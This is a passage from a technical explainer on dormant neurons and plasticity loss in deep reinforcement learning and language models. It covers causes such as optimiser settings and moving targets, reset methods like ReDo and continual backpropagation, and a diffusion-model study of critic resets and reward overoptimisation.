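Regularisation can kill neurons too. In ResNet-18, stronger weight penalties led to more dead neurons. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's total to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by a scale γ and adds a shift β. With γ = 1 and β = −1, the neuron is active only when the normalised total exceeds 1, or on about 16% of inputs if the totals follow a normal distribution. If a penalty shrinks γ to 0.25 while β stays at −1, the normalised total has to exceed 4, which happens on about 3 in 100,000 inputs.

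Dufort-Labbé and colleagues wanted neurons to die so they could remove them and shrink the network. They therefore penalised the scale γ but not the shift β, because a negative β helps keep the total below zero.

A weight penalty can both limit overfitting and kill neurons, so networks with more dead neurons might overfit less even if the dead neurons have no effect. A study comparing two critics therefore needs to train both with the same penalties.

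Many more neurons also died under Adam than under SGD with momentum. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε. The numerator reacts faster than the denominator, so if a weight's gradient has been near zero for a long time and then jumps to a new value, the first step is about three times the learning rate at Adam's usual settings. If the gradient stays at that value, the tenth step is about 6.5 times the learning rate.

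Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that sudden large steps like these kill neurons, and that a larger ε would prevent many of the deaths. They note that reinforcement learning researchers often use a larger ε because it works better in practice, and preventing these deaths might be part of the reason it does.

### Moving targets

In reinforcement learning, neurons may also go dormant because the targets and inputs change during training. DQN's target for a move is the reward for that move plus a discounted prediction of later rewards. That prediction comes from the target network, a delayed copy of the agent's network, so the targets change as the agent learns. The agent's inputs also change, because it sees different parts of the game as it improves. Sokar and colleagues ran experiments to separate the effects of these two changes.

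In the first experiment, a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of dead neurons fell during training when the labels were fixed, but rose when they were shuffled every 20 epochs, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. The images were the same throughout, so the changing labels must have caused the difference. The optimiser was SGD with momentum, so the effect doesn't require Adam.

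In the second experiment, the researchers trained DQN agents offline, on a fixed set of recorded games, and dead neurons still accumulated. When they also replaced the changing training targets with fixed random ones, the share of dead neurons fell.

| Training | Inputs | Targets | Share of dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | Fixed | Fixed | Fell |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | Fixed | Changed every 20 epochs | Rose |
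| Ordinary DQN | Changing | Changing | Rose |
| Offline DQN | Fixed | Changing | Rose |
| Offline DQN, random targets | Fixed | Fixed | Fell |

The share of dead neurons rose whenever the targets changed and fell whenever they were fixed. Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the main cause and that changing inputs are not a major one. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because none of the experiments combined changing inputs with fixed targets. The experiments show that dead neurons can accumulate even when the inputs don't change, but changing inputs could still add to the problem.

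*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to take changing inputs more seriously. If an agent stores every game it plays and learns from all of them equally, the newest game makes up only 1/k of the data after k games, or 0.1% after 1,000 games. Even if the agent's play has changed a lot, the new experience has little influence on the gradient. The theory traces the loss of plasticity to both changing data and changing targets, but it concerns plasticity in general and doesn't predict how many neurons will go dormant.

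### Why changing targets might silence neurons

A formal argument in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* links changing conditions to dormancy. Let e be the gap between a network's current weights and the best weights for its current data and targets. After one step with learning rate α, the gap is approximately

eₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − αHₜ)eₜ − αbₜ

where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ describes the curvature of the loss. The term bₜ is the gradient that appears when the data or targets change. If nothing changes, bₜ is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero. If conditions keep changing, each new bₜ reopens the gap, so the network never settles.

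A persistent gap could push a neuron's total up as easily as down, so it doesn't explain dormancy on its own, but it could when combined with the fact that dead neurons stay dead. Each change of target produces large errors and therefore large steps, as in the example with the halved targets. These steps push some neurons into the dead region, and the next change can do the same to the rest. This would explain why dead neurons increased sharply each time the CIFAR-10 labels changed, although Sokar and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly.

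If this explanation is right, gradual changes should make fewer neurons dormant than sudden ones. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found this pattern. They gave MNIST images random labels and trained a small network on one set of labels after another. With sudden switches, accuracy had dropped considerably after 20 tasks. When they spread each switch over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect and fewer neurons were dormant. Halfway through each gradual switch, the labels gave every category the same probability. These softer labels, rather than the smaller steps, may explain some of the improvement.

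In a critic trained on a learned reward, changing targets might make fewer neurons dormant than they do in a DQN agent. The reward model is frozen, so the score of a given image never changes. The expected score for a prompt does change, because the policy produces different images as it learns, but one policy update usually changes it only a little.

### More updates, wider networks and leaky ReLU

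Sokar and colleagues also varied the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step of play. They tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Higher ratios led to more dormant neurons and lower game scores.

The extra gradient updates may not be the only reason neurons went dormant. As the replay ratio rose, the researchers also shortened the interval between updates of the target network, from 8,000 steps at the lowest ratio to 1,000 at the highest, so agents that made more gradient updates also had targets that changed more often. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to raise the replay ratio while keeping the target network on its original schedule.

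"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested whether a lower learning rate could compensate for more frequent updates. With the replay ratio at 1, four times the default, it cut the learning rate to a quarter. The agents had fewer dormant neurons and scored higher, but a large share of neurons was still dormant, so the size of the steps was only part of the problem.

Another test replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. A neuron with only negative totals still receives a gradient, so it should be able to recover. The dormant share fell only slightly, which suggests that exact zero gradients aren't the whole explanation. The test isn't decisive, though, because the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is 100 times smaller than it would be with a positive total, so recovery could be very slow.

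When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers, the percentage of dormant neurons stayed about the same and scores improved only slightly. In ResNet-18, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that a larger percentage of neurons died in wider networks, but the number of live neurons still rose. A wide critic with a high percentage of dormant neurons may therefore have more working neurons than a narrow critic with a low percentage.

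### Dormancy with fixed targets

Neurons can become inactive even when the training targets are fixed. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports this in one layer of image classifiers trained on fixed labels. Late in training, the share of inactive neurons rose from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Most of these neurons were silent for some categories and active for others. They may have specialised in a few kinds of image. Neurons in an image critic could similarly respond only to certain prompts.

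Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) give stronger evidence in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that neurons can go dormant without a change of task. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on eight languages in turn, starting with English and Chinese and ending with Russian. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens, and after the eighth they repeated the cycle with new text.

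To measure plasticity, the researchers copied the model at the end of each cycle and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages. They tracked how quickly its errors on unseen Vietnamese text fell, then discarded the copy. Models of every size eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began after about 6 languages in the smallest model and 118 in the largest. It roughly followed a power law, with each doubling of the number of parameters delaying the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

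The researchers also counted neurons with a dormancy score of 0.01 or less in the 12-million, 53-million and 106-million-parameter models. The dormant share rose in the two larger ones, mostly in a single layer:

- In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth of nine layers were dormant.
- In the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the neurons in the tenth of eleven layers were dormant.

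If the other eight layers of the 53-million-parameter model had no dormant neurons, the share for the whole network would be only about 11%.

The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three. Its share of dormant neurons didn't rise after the fifth cycle, but it kept getting slower at learning Vietnamese. Dormant neurons may have contributed to the decline in the larger models, but something else must have caused at least part of it in this one.

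*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) describes several other causes of lost plasticity. Adam's running averages may reflect old tasks, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each language, so this is unlikely to explain their results. Weights can also grow too large. In a layer followed by normalisation, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size.

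A third cause is that a layer can come to transmit some signals much more strongly than others. Gradients in the weakly transmitted directions shrink before they reach earlier layers, which slows learning on tasks that depend on those directions. These problems can all occur even when no neuron is silent.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models, with up to 27 million parameters, on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, so the task never changed. All three still eventually lost plasticity and accumulated dormant neurons. The largest took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on the languages in turn. Switching tasks seems to speed up the decline but isn't necessary for it.

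This result shows that moving targets, the main cause of dead neurons in Sokar and colleagues' DQN experiments, can't explain every case of dormancy. Gradient noise is another possible cause, since it is present even when the targets are fixed. However, the language models used GELU, so their inactive neurons still received small gradients and dormancy would have been easier to reverse.

### Matching each cause to a check

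Researchers can rule out some causes without retraining. They can first measure the offset of the critic's inputs and count its dead neurons before the first update, then run a fixed set of inputs through saved copies of the critic and plot the dormant share of each layer over time. Dead neurons before the first update point to the inputs as the cause, a burst of deaths in the first steps points to the learning rate, and later jumps in the dormant share point to changes in the targets.

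The remaining checks change one setting at a time and train a new critic, with several runs for each setting.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs far from zero | Subtract the average input | More neurons are alive at the start and stay alive |
| Steps too large | Lower the learning rate for the affected layer | Fewer neurons die, especially early on |
| Gradient noise | Use larger batches for the same number of steps | Fewer neurons die |
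| Weight penalty | Remove the penalty, or the part that covers normalisation scales | Fewer neurons die |
| Adam's sudden steps | Increase ε or use SGD with momentum | Fewer neurons die after jumps in the gradient |
| Too many updates | Make fewer critic updates per batch of new outputs | The dormant share rises more slowly |
| Moving targets | Freeze the policy and keep training the critic on stored outputs and rewards | The dormant share stops rising |
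| Specialised neurons | Count separately for each type of prompt and stage of generation | Neurons are silent in some groups and active in others |

Freezing the policy holds both the critic's inputs and its targets constant, so this test can't show which of the two was causing dormancy. If the share of dormant neurons stops rising, a second test can keep the policy frozen and change only the targets, for example by shuffling the stored rewards among the images at regular intervals. If the share then rises again, changing targets are enough to cause dormancy in that critic. If the share keeps rising in the first test, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the noise, the penalties or the optimiser.

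## How to reset dormant neurons, and what resetting gains

Changing the learning rate, the penalties or the inputs can stop neurons from going dormant, but these changes also affect the neurons that still work. A reset is more selective because it gives new weights only to the dormant neurons. But it both removes a dormant neuron and adds a working one, and several of the experiments below try to separate these two effects.

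### The ReDo procedure

Sokar and colleagues call their method ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". In their Atari experiments, the training code ran these steps after every 1,000 updates:

1. Run a batch of 64 inputs through the network and compute the dormancy score of every hidden neuron.
2. Select the neurons with scores at or below τ.
3. Redraw their incoming weights at random, from the distribution used at the start of training.
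4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

Step 4 prevents the reset from disturbing what the network has already learned. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives 2 from the active neurons, plus the output of one other neuron multiplied by its outgoing weight. The table shows how different resets affect the total.

| State of the other neuron | Its output | Its outgoing weight | Total in the next layer |
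|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| Dormant but not dead | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.04 |
| After a ReDo reset | 1.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| After a reset with a random outgoing weight | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.90 |

With τ = 0, the reset does not change the network's output, because a dead neuron outputs zero before the reset and its outgoing weights are zero afterwards. With a higher threshold, the reset removes a small contribution, such as the 0.04 in the second row. That contribution can be larger if the neuron has large outgoing weights, which the dormancy score does not include.

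Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights on five Atari games, and the agents scored lower. They attribute this to the sudden change in the network's output. In DQN, this change could also distort later training targets, which are computed partly from the network's own predictions. Rescaling the new incoming weights to match those of the active neurons made little difference.

After a reset, the next update can move a neuron's outgoing weights away from zero. Gradients reach its incoming weights only after that happens.

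Resetting a dormant neuron works only if the neuron then responds to some inputs. If the average input is far from zero, the neuron may be dead again immediately, and subtracting that average would be a better remedy than repeated resets.

### Results on Atari games

The main test used DQN on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game. Each run lasted 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length. To combine the games, Sokar and colleagues scaled the scores relative to human performance and averaged the middle half, so that a few extreme scores couldn't dominate the average.

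Agents with ReDo avoided the usual drop in scores at high replay ratios and benefited from the extra updates. The pattern was similar when the researchers calculated targets from three steps of reward instead of one, and when they used a larger network with residual connections. In tests on 26 games with ten runs each, ReDo also helped DrQ(ε), an agent designed to learn from little experience, at high replay ratios.

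In another comparison, every DQN agent received the same number of updates. With ReDo, agents with a replay ratio of 1 scored almost as well as agents with a ratio of 0.25, although they had played only a quarter as much. Without ReDo, the higher ratio lowered the score.

At a replay ratio of 1, DQN networks with four times the usual width scored far lower than networks of normal width with ReDo resets. The wider networks also gained from ReDo, which suggests that much of their added capacity had been unused.

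Sokar and colleagues then compared ReDo, at a replay ratio of 1, with weight decay and with the method of Nikishin and colleagues, which periodically resets a whole layer near the end of the network. Sokar's team tried four settings for each of these two remedies and used the best. ReDo beat both, and they performed about equally well. Resetting a whole layer erases working neurons as well as dormant ones, so the agent needs many updates to recover.

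The researchers chose ReDo's threshold and reset interval using five of the 17 games, which may have inflated its results. But they kept the same settings for the residual network and DrQ(ε), so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Results on robot-control tasks

Agents performed about as well with ReDo as without it on four standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, while full resets and weight decay usually lowered performance. The agents used SAC, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic as separate networks, and dormant neurons accumulated in both.

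Sokar and colleagues suggest that the networks were larger than these tasks required. To test this, they narrowed the policy and critic networks on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, and ran each version five times.

| Width of the networks | SAC | SAC with ReDo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3,964 ± 953 | 4,472 ± 648 | +13% |
| A quarter | 2,016 ± 102 | 2,115 ± 212 | +5% |

Both differences favour ReDo, but they are small compared with the variation between runs. The narrowest networks gained less than the half-width networks, though they should have gained the most if spare capacity were the whole explanation.

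The resets were also much rarer than in the Atari tests. They happened every 200,000 steps in runs of a million steps, and applied only to neurons that were completely dead. Each run therefore had at most five rounds of resets, which may have been too few to matter.

These tests are closer to the image study than the Atari tests are, because SAC has a separate critic. But they don't show what happens when only the critic is reset, and the reward was the true measure of success, so agents had no flawed learned reward to overfit.

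### What dormant neurons do

When Sokar and colleagues removed dormant neurons from DQN, its scores did not change, and the same was true of SAC. If removing dormant neurons without replacing them has no effect on the score, ReDo's gains must come from the new, active neurons.

The next experiment tested whether a network with many dormant neurons could still learn. The researchers took a DQN network whose training on the game Demon Attack, at a replay ratio of 1, had left many of its neurons dormant, and trained it to reproduce the predictions of another agent that played well. These targets were fixed, so this was ordinary supervised learning. A network with fresh random weights improved steadily on this task, but the old network got worse as training went on, and more of its neurons went dormant.

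This shows that the old network had lost plasticity, but dormancy wasn't the only difference between the two networks. The old one had also trained on 40 million frames of play, which could have left it with large weights or other problems. A stronger test would include a copy of the old network with its dormant neurons reset, and a fresh network with the same number of neurons deleted. If dormancy were the main problem, the reset copy would learn almost as well as a fresh network, and the fresh network with deletions would learn poorly.

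The researchers also tested whether it matters which neurons ReDo resets. Every 1,000 steps, they reset a predetermined percentage of neurons, which started at 10% and gradually fell to zero. Resetting the neurons with the lowest dormancy scores worked, but resetting random neurons or those with the highest scores made performance collapse.

ReDo's benefit therefore doesn't come simply from adding randomness to the network. The collapse shows that active neurons are useful, but it doesn't prove that dormant ones are harmful, because resetting an active neuron erases whatever it has learned. At the initial rate of 10%, a randomly chosen neuron would keep its weights for only about 10,000 updates on average.

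### Continual backpropagation

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, developed the main alternative to ReDo. Their method, continual backpropagation, replaces a few neurons at a time throughout training. It ranks neurons by a running estimate of how much each one contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

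Here u is the neuron's utility, h is its current output and the v's are its outgoing weights. At each step, the method multiplies the number of neurons in the layer by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the method resets the neuron with the lowest utility in the same way as ReDo. With 512 neurons and a replacement rate of 0.00001, this happens about once every 200 updates.

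A new neuron has a utility of zero because its outgoing weights are zero, so the method would immediately reset it again. To prevent this, the method exempts new neurons for a set number of updates, between 100 and 10,000 in the main experiments. ReDo doesn't need this rule because it selects neurons only by their activations, and a new neuron usually responds to its inputs.

Dohare and colleagues tested the method on much longer training runs than usual:

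| Task | Ordinary training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Telling two kinds of image apart, with a new pair for each task | Accuracy started at up to 88% but fell to about the level of a linear network by the 2,000th task | The network kept its ability to learn over 5,000 tasks |
| Classifying images as the number of categories grew from 5 to 100 | Final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network retrained from scratch | The network showed no loss of plasticity |
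| Walking with a simulated four-legged robot for 50 million steps | Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed | Performance kept improving |

In the walking task, the researchers combined continual backpropagation with a small weight penalty, because without it the results were very sensitive to the settings. The ordinary agents used PPO, and most of their neurons went dormant even though the robot's environment never changed.

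They also ran a preliminary comparison with ReDo on the walking task, trying 15 combinations of threshold and reset interval. PPO with ReDo and a weight penalty did much better than plain PPO, but its performance still declined over time. It also did worse than PPO with only a weight penalty, although that penalty was ten times as strong. The measures that ReDo and continual backpropagation use to choose neurons had worked about equally well on Atari, so the advantage of continual backpropagation may come from its timing or from the longer runs.

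Continual backpropagation replaces the least useful neurons even when none are dormant, so its success isn't evidence about dormancy specifically. Dohare and colleagues describe dead neurons as one cause of lost plasticity, but two of their other results show that the number of dead neurons can be a poor guide to how much plasticity a network has lost. They trained networks on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way. A weight penalty reduced the loss of plasticity even though the share of dead neurons kept rising. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worsened the loss of plasticity but left the share of dead neurons about the same.

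### Reward inflation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Inflation* that methods that leave fewer dormant neurons do not always give better results, which suggests that dormant neurons are not the main obstacle to learning. They multiplied an agent's rewards by a factor that grew slowly during training. At an inflation rate of 2%, the factor grew by 2% every 100,000 steps, or about 81% over a run of 3 million steps. The researchers always judged the agents by the original rewards.

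They tested several rates with SAC on eight MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per setting. For each task they rescaled performance so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 100. The table shows the results averaged over the eight tasks.

| Inflation rate | Growth in rewards by the end | Dead neurons at the end | Rescaled performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 59% | 68.6 |
| 2% | 1.8 times | 55% | 81.3 |
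| 10% | 17 times | 50% | 46.6 |

Inflation of 10% left the fewest dead neurons of the three rates but performed worst of any positive rate. Shrinking the rewards by 2% every 100,000 steps did even worse, scoring 36.8, and in the simulated running task HalfCheetah it also left more dead neurons than constant rewards. Moving from shrinking rewards to mild inflation thus reduced dormancy and improved performance, but raising inflation beyond about 2% hurt performance while further reducing dormancy.

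This doesn't mean that reviving neurons harmed the agents, because inflation also affects learning in other ways. According to Lee and colleagues' theory, inflation reduces dormancy by keeping gradients large as the agent improves, and the critic's gradients grow roughly with the square of the reward scale. At 10% inflation, that would make them about 300 times larger by the end. Adam cancels much of an overall change in scale, but the critic must still track targets that keep growing. Inflation also gives recent experience more weight than older experience, which can help or harm learning even if dormancy doesn't change.

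The researchers' test of ReDo is more direct because it doesn't change the rewards. They reset neurons every 1,000 steps, far more often than Sokar and colleagues did in their own MuJoCo tests. The average share of dead neurons across the eight tasks fell from 59% to 23%, but performance didn't consistently improve. On the simulated humanoid, for example, the share fell from 77% to 35%, while the average return went from 5,826 to 5,494, a difference of about one standard deviation. Infrequent resets therefore can't be the only reason ReDo failed to consistently improve performance on these tasks.

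Other studies found similar results. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* tested ReDo at three thresholds on five humanoid tasks, and agents with ReDo performed about as well as agents without it. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, ReDo sometimes reduced the share of dormant neurons without improving performance.

Resets seem to help most when a network has already lost plasticity. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared large dense networks, which have all their connections, with large sparse ones, which have only some. In the dense networks, the critic's share of dormant neurons rose and its gradients shrank late in training, and resets greatly improved performance. The sparse networks largely avoided these problems, and resets either didn't help them or made them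 slightly worse.

### Is dormancy a cause or a marker?

One interpretation is that dormancy causes a network to lose plasticity, because dormant neurons leave it with less capacity to learn something new. This would explain why ReDo works on Atari at high replay ratios, and why it matters which neurons ReDo resets. It is also consistent with the weak results on MuJoCo. Losing neurons should matter little if the remaining ones are enough for the task, as they were for the Pong agents Norton studied.

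The other reading is that large updates, growing weights or changing targets damage the network, and dormant neurons are one visible sign of the damage. This explains why a weight penalty can preserve plasticity while neurons keep dying, and why the 12-million-parameter language model kept losing plasticity after its share of dormant neurons had stopped rising. It also fits a result from Wu and colleagues, whose agents sampled recent experience more often than old experience. The agents learned better and had fewer neurons with very small gradients, although no neurons were reset.

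Deciding between these readings requires a measure of plasticity that doesn't depend on dormancy. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, proposed training copies of a network on new, random targets:

plasticity = b − average loss after training on the new targets

The baseline b is the loss from a simple prediction, such as the average target. The researchers trained each copy for 2,000 steps. A network that can still learn reaches a low loss and so has a high plasticity score. They compared these scores with several suspected causes, including the number of dead neurons, and found that none could explain the loss of plasticity in every setting. Networks often lost plasticity even when few of their neurons were stuck at zero or another constant value. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also found that no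 existing explanation, including dormancy, was sufficient across all the problems it studied.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that plasticity loss has several causes that can operate independently. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict random numbers with a large constant added. Although the targets stayed fixed during this training, the networks were slower to learn new targets afterwards, and a larger constant made this worse. A critic could have this problem if its learned reward is always far from zero. Fixing any single cause wasn't always enough to preserve plasticity, but combining layer normalisation with weight decay was highly effective.

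The two readings are compatible because dead neurons can reduce a network's ability to learn, but that ability can also decline without them, and many networks have more neurons than they need. The evidence that dormant neurons contribute to this decline is strongest in DQN at high replay ratios, where resetting them helped and resetting other neurons did harm. It is much weaker for the robot-control agents, which had separate critics. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, still describe the question as contested.

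Resets can also make a network forget useful things it has learned. Nisioti and colleagues trained agents on sequences of changing tasks and found that three modified versions of PPO, including one with ReDo, recovered some plasticity but forgot more of what they had learned. A reset critic could similarly lose information that had made its predictions more stable.

In the image study, Zhang and colleagues reset neurons in the critic and saw more overoptimisation. The explanation depends on whether dormancy had been limiting what the critic could learn. If it had, the resets should have made the critic fit the learned reward more closely. If dormancy was only a marker, the resets could have lowered the share of dormant neurons without improving the fit, and the extra overoptimisation would need another explanation.

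## The image-generation experiment behind the regulariser claim

Zhang and colleagues investigated the causes of reward overoptimisation in image generators. They suspected that one cause was the usual practice of rewarding only the finished image, which ignores the many steps that produce it. They added a critic to give each step its own signal. The regulariser claim comes from what happened when they reset different groups of neurons in that critic.

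### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, using a text prompt as a guide. In its original training, a program adds random noise to real images in small steps, and a network learns to reverse those steps. Stable Diffusion, the model in this experiment, works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it into a picture at the end, as *HERO* (2024) explains.

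Each step is partly random. If xₜ is the image with t steps still to go, the next image is

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, t, c) + σₜ · noise

where c is the prompt, μ is the network's prediction and σₜ sets the amount of fresh noise. The noise follows a normal distribution, so the training code can calculate how likely the model was to take the step it took. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / 2σₜ². To make a step more likely, training moves the prediction μ closer to the image that the step produced.

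### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used these probabilities to treat denoising as a reinforcement learning problem. In their method, DDPO, the state is the prompt, the partly denoised image and the number of steps left. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The only reward comes at the end, when a reward model scores the finished picture. The basic update adds up a term for each step:

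update = Σₜ r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here r is the reward and x₀ is the finished image. Every step gets the same reward, so a step that set the composition gets as much credit as one that sharpened the fur. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leads the model to favour features that form late in denoising and to overfit to the final score. Their experiments test whether giving each step its own signal helps, but not whether late features are the reason it helps.

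An ordinary reward model can't provide that signal, because its training images are clean and the intermediate ones are noisy. Retraining it on noisy images would be expensive. The researchers instead trained a critic to forecast the final score from the partly denoised image:

signal at step t = R(x₀, c) − V(xₜ, c)

R is the learned reward for the finished image and V is the critic's forecast. Training minimises the squared difference between V and R. Zhang and colleagues call the signal a temporal reward, although it has the form of an advantage. They named the method Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization, or TDPO.

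The invented example below follows one image with a final score of 6.5. Images for the same prompt score 6.0 on average. The last column is based on the assumption that DDPO subtracts this average from the reward.

| Steps completed | Critic's forecast | Signal in TDPO | Signal in DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 45 | 6.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

After 45 steps, the critic's prediction was slightly higher than the image's actual score, so TDPO makes the next step a little less likely. DDPO makes every step more likely by the same amount.

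### The training set-up

The policy was Stable Diffusion v1.4. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In each epoch, the model generated 256 images in 50 denoising steps each. The training code then made 100 updates, two for each denoising step, so each update averaged over 128 images.

The original DDPO makes only two updates per epoch. Zhang and colleagues ran it with both two and 100 updates per epoch to separate the effect of the critic from the effect of updating more often.

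The critic had a small trainable network on top of the reward model's encoder. The network had five layers, with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 units, so 83% of its 1,232 hidden neurons were in the first layer. The standard version used ReLU, so its neurons could be completely dead.

The researchers trained every weight in the small network using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The optimiser's constant ε was 10⁻⁸. The research on neuron deaths described earlier suggests that such a small ε may cause more neurons to die.

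One experiment shows that a critic given unsuitable features can slow the policy's learning. While training on one reward, HPSv2, the researchers gave the critic the encoder from another, Aesthetic Score. The policy then became much worse at raising its HPSv2 score. The experiment measured only the reward used in training, so it doesn't show whether a worse critic also reduces overoptimisation.

### Measuring overoptimisation with other rewards

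The study used four learned rewards:

| Reward | What it learned from | Prompts used in training | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 176,000 human ratings of images | 45 animal names | Training |
| PickScore | Human preferences | The same 45 names | Training and judging |
| HPSv2 | Human preferences | 802 prompts from its own dataset | Training and judging |
| ImageReward | Human preferences | None | Judging only |

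Zhang and colleagues measured overoptimisation through cross-reward generalisation. They trained a model on one reward and scored its images with another that was not used in training. They used ImageReward to score models trained on Aesthetic Score, PickScore for those trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 for those trained on PickScore. Each graph has the training reward on the horizontal axis and the other reward on the vertical axis.

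The experiment compares models that have reached the same training reward. If two models both reach an Aesthetic Score of 7, but one has an ImageReward of 0.8 and the other 0.3, the second has lost more quality, as measured by ImageReward, for the same training reward. Comparing the models after equal amounts of training would be less fair, because a model that had barely learned anything might still have a good ImageReward score.

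The researchers count both a falling curve and a slowly rising one as signs of overoptimisation. When they report that a change made overoptimisation worse, they mean that the other reward did worse relative to the training reward, not necessarily that it fell below its starting value.

Other researchers have since used similar tests. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) reports cross-reward generalisation for a method that steers image generation without changing any weights. *NoiseTilt* (2026) also optimises Aesthetic Score, checks the images with ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, and tests how well they match the prompt.

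The judges are still models, so they can share errors with the training reward or have errors of their own. According to *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Aesthetic Score, unlike the other three rewards, was not trained on data about how well an image matches its text. An image model trained on Aesthetic Score can therefore earn a high score for a beautiful picture of the wrong animal. A low ImageReward score may then reflect neglect of the prompt, which is only one form of overoptimisation.

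### Results before any resets

For the same number of images scored, TDPO reached a higher reward than both versions of DDPO on all three training rewards. It also generalised better across rewards than DDPO and AlignProp, a method that sends gradients from the reward model back through the denoising steps. Increasing DDPO's updates from 2 to 100 per epoch made it learn faster but overoptimise more, so frequent updates alone can't explain why TDPO did better.

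TDPO kept its advantage on eight animals that were not in the training prompts, including a snail and an octopus. At the same Aesthetic Score of about 7, AlignProp's images had a single painting style and DDPO's a single photographic style, while TDPO's included both. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* reports that newer methods with high reward scores still often produce images that are overexposed or all in one style.

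### Resetting the critic's neurons

The share of dead neurons in TDPO's critic rose slowly during training. The overlap between the current and earlier sets of dormant neurons stayed at 100%, so neurons did not recover once they became dormant, which is usual for dead ReLU neurons.

Zhang and colleagues then reset groups of neurons, with a threshold of 0, every 10 epochs. This is 1,000 updates, the same interval as in the Atari experiments with ReDo. Zhang and colleagues compared the variants on models trained on Aesthetic Score and evaluated them mainly with ImageReward.

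| Neurons reset in the critic | Overoptimisation compared with no resets |
|---|---|
| Dormant | Worse |
| All | Worse, but less so than with dormant resets |
| Active | Reduced |

The researchers published these results as curves, without a table of values, so the order of the variants is clearer than the size of the differences. Their settings list a single random seed, 42, so the order may depend partly on chance.

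Resetting dormant neurons kept the share of them in the critic below its usual level throughout training, but it had the opposite effect on the outcome to the one ReDo had on Atari.

Active resets increased the dormant share considerably. This may be because they replace only working neurons, and some of the replacements die, so dead neurons accumulate. If 10% of a layer is dead, and 5% of newly drawn neurons start dead or die before the next reset, the dead share would be 14.5% after one reset and 46% after ten.

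The researchers gave the active neurons new random incoming and outgoing weights, whereas ReDo sets the outgoing weights to zero. Dead neurons contribute nothing to the critic's forecast, so resetting all the active ones erases almost everything the critic has learned. It then has to start again with fewer working neurons than a new network would have.

This description fits the large first layer best. In later layers, a dead neuron's incoming weights are also the outgoing weights of neurons in the previous layer, so an active reset redraws many of them and could revive the neuron.

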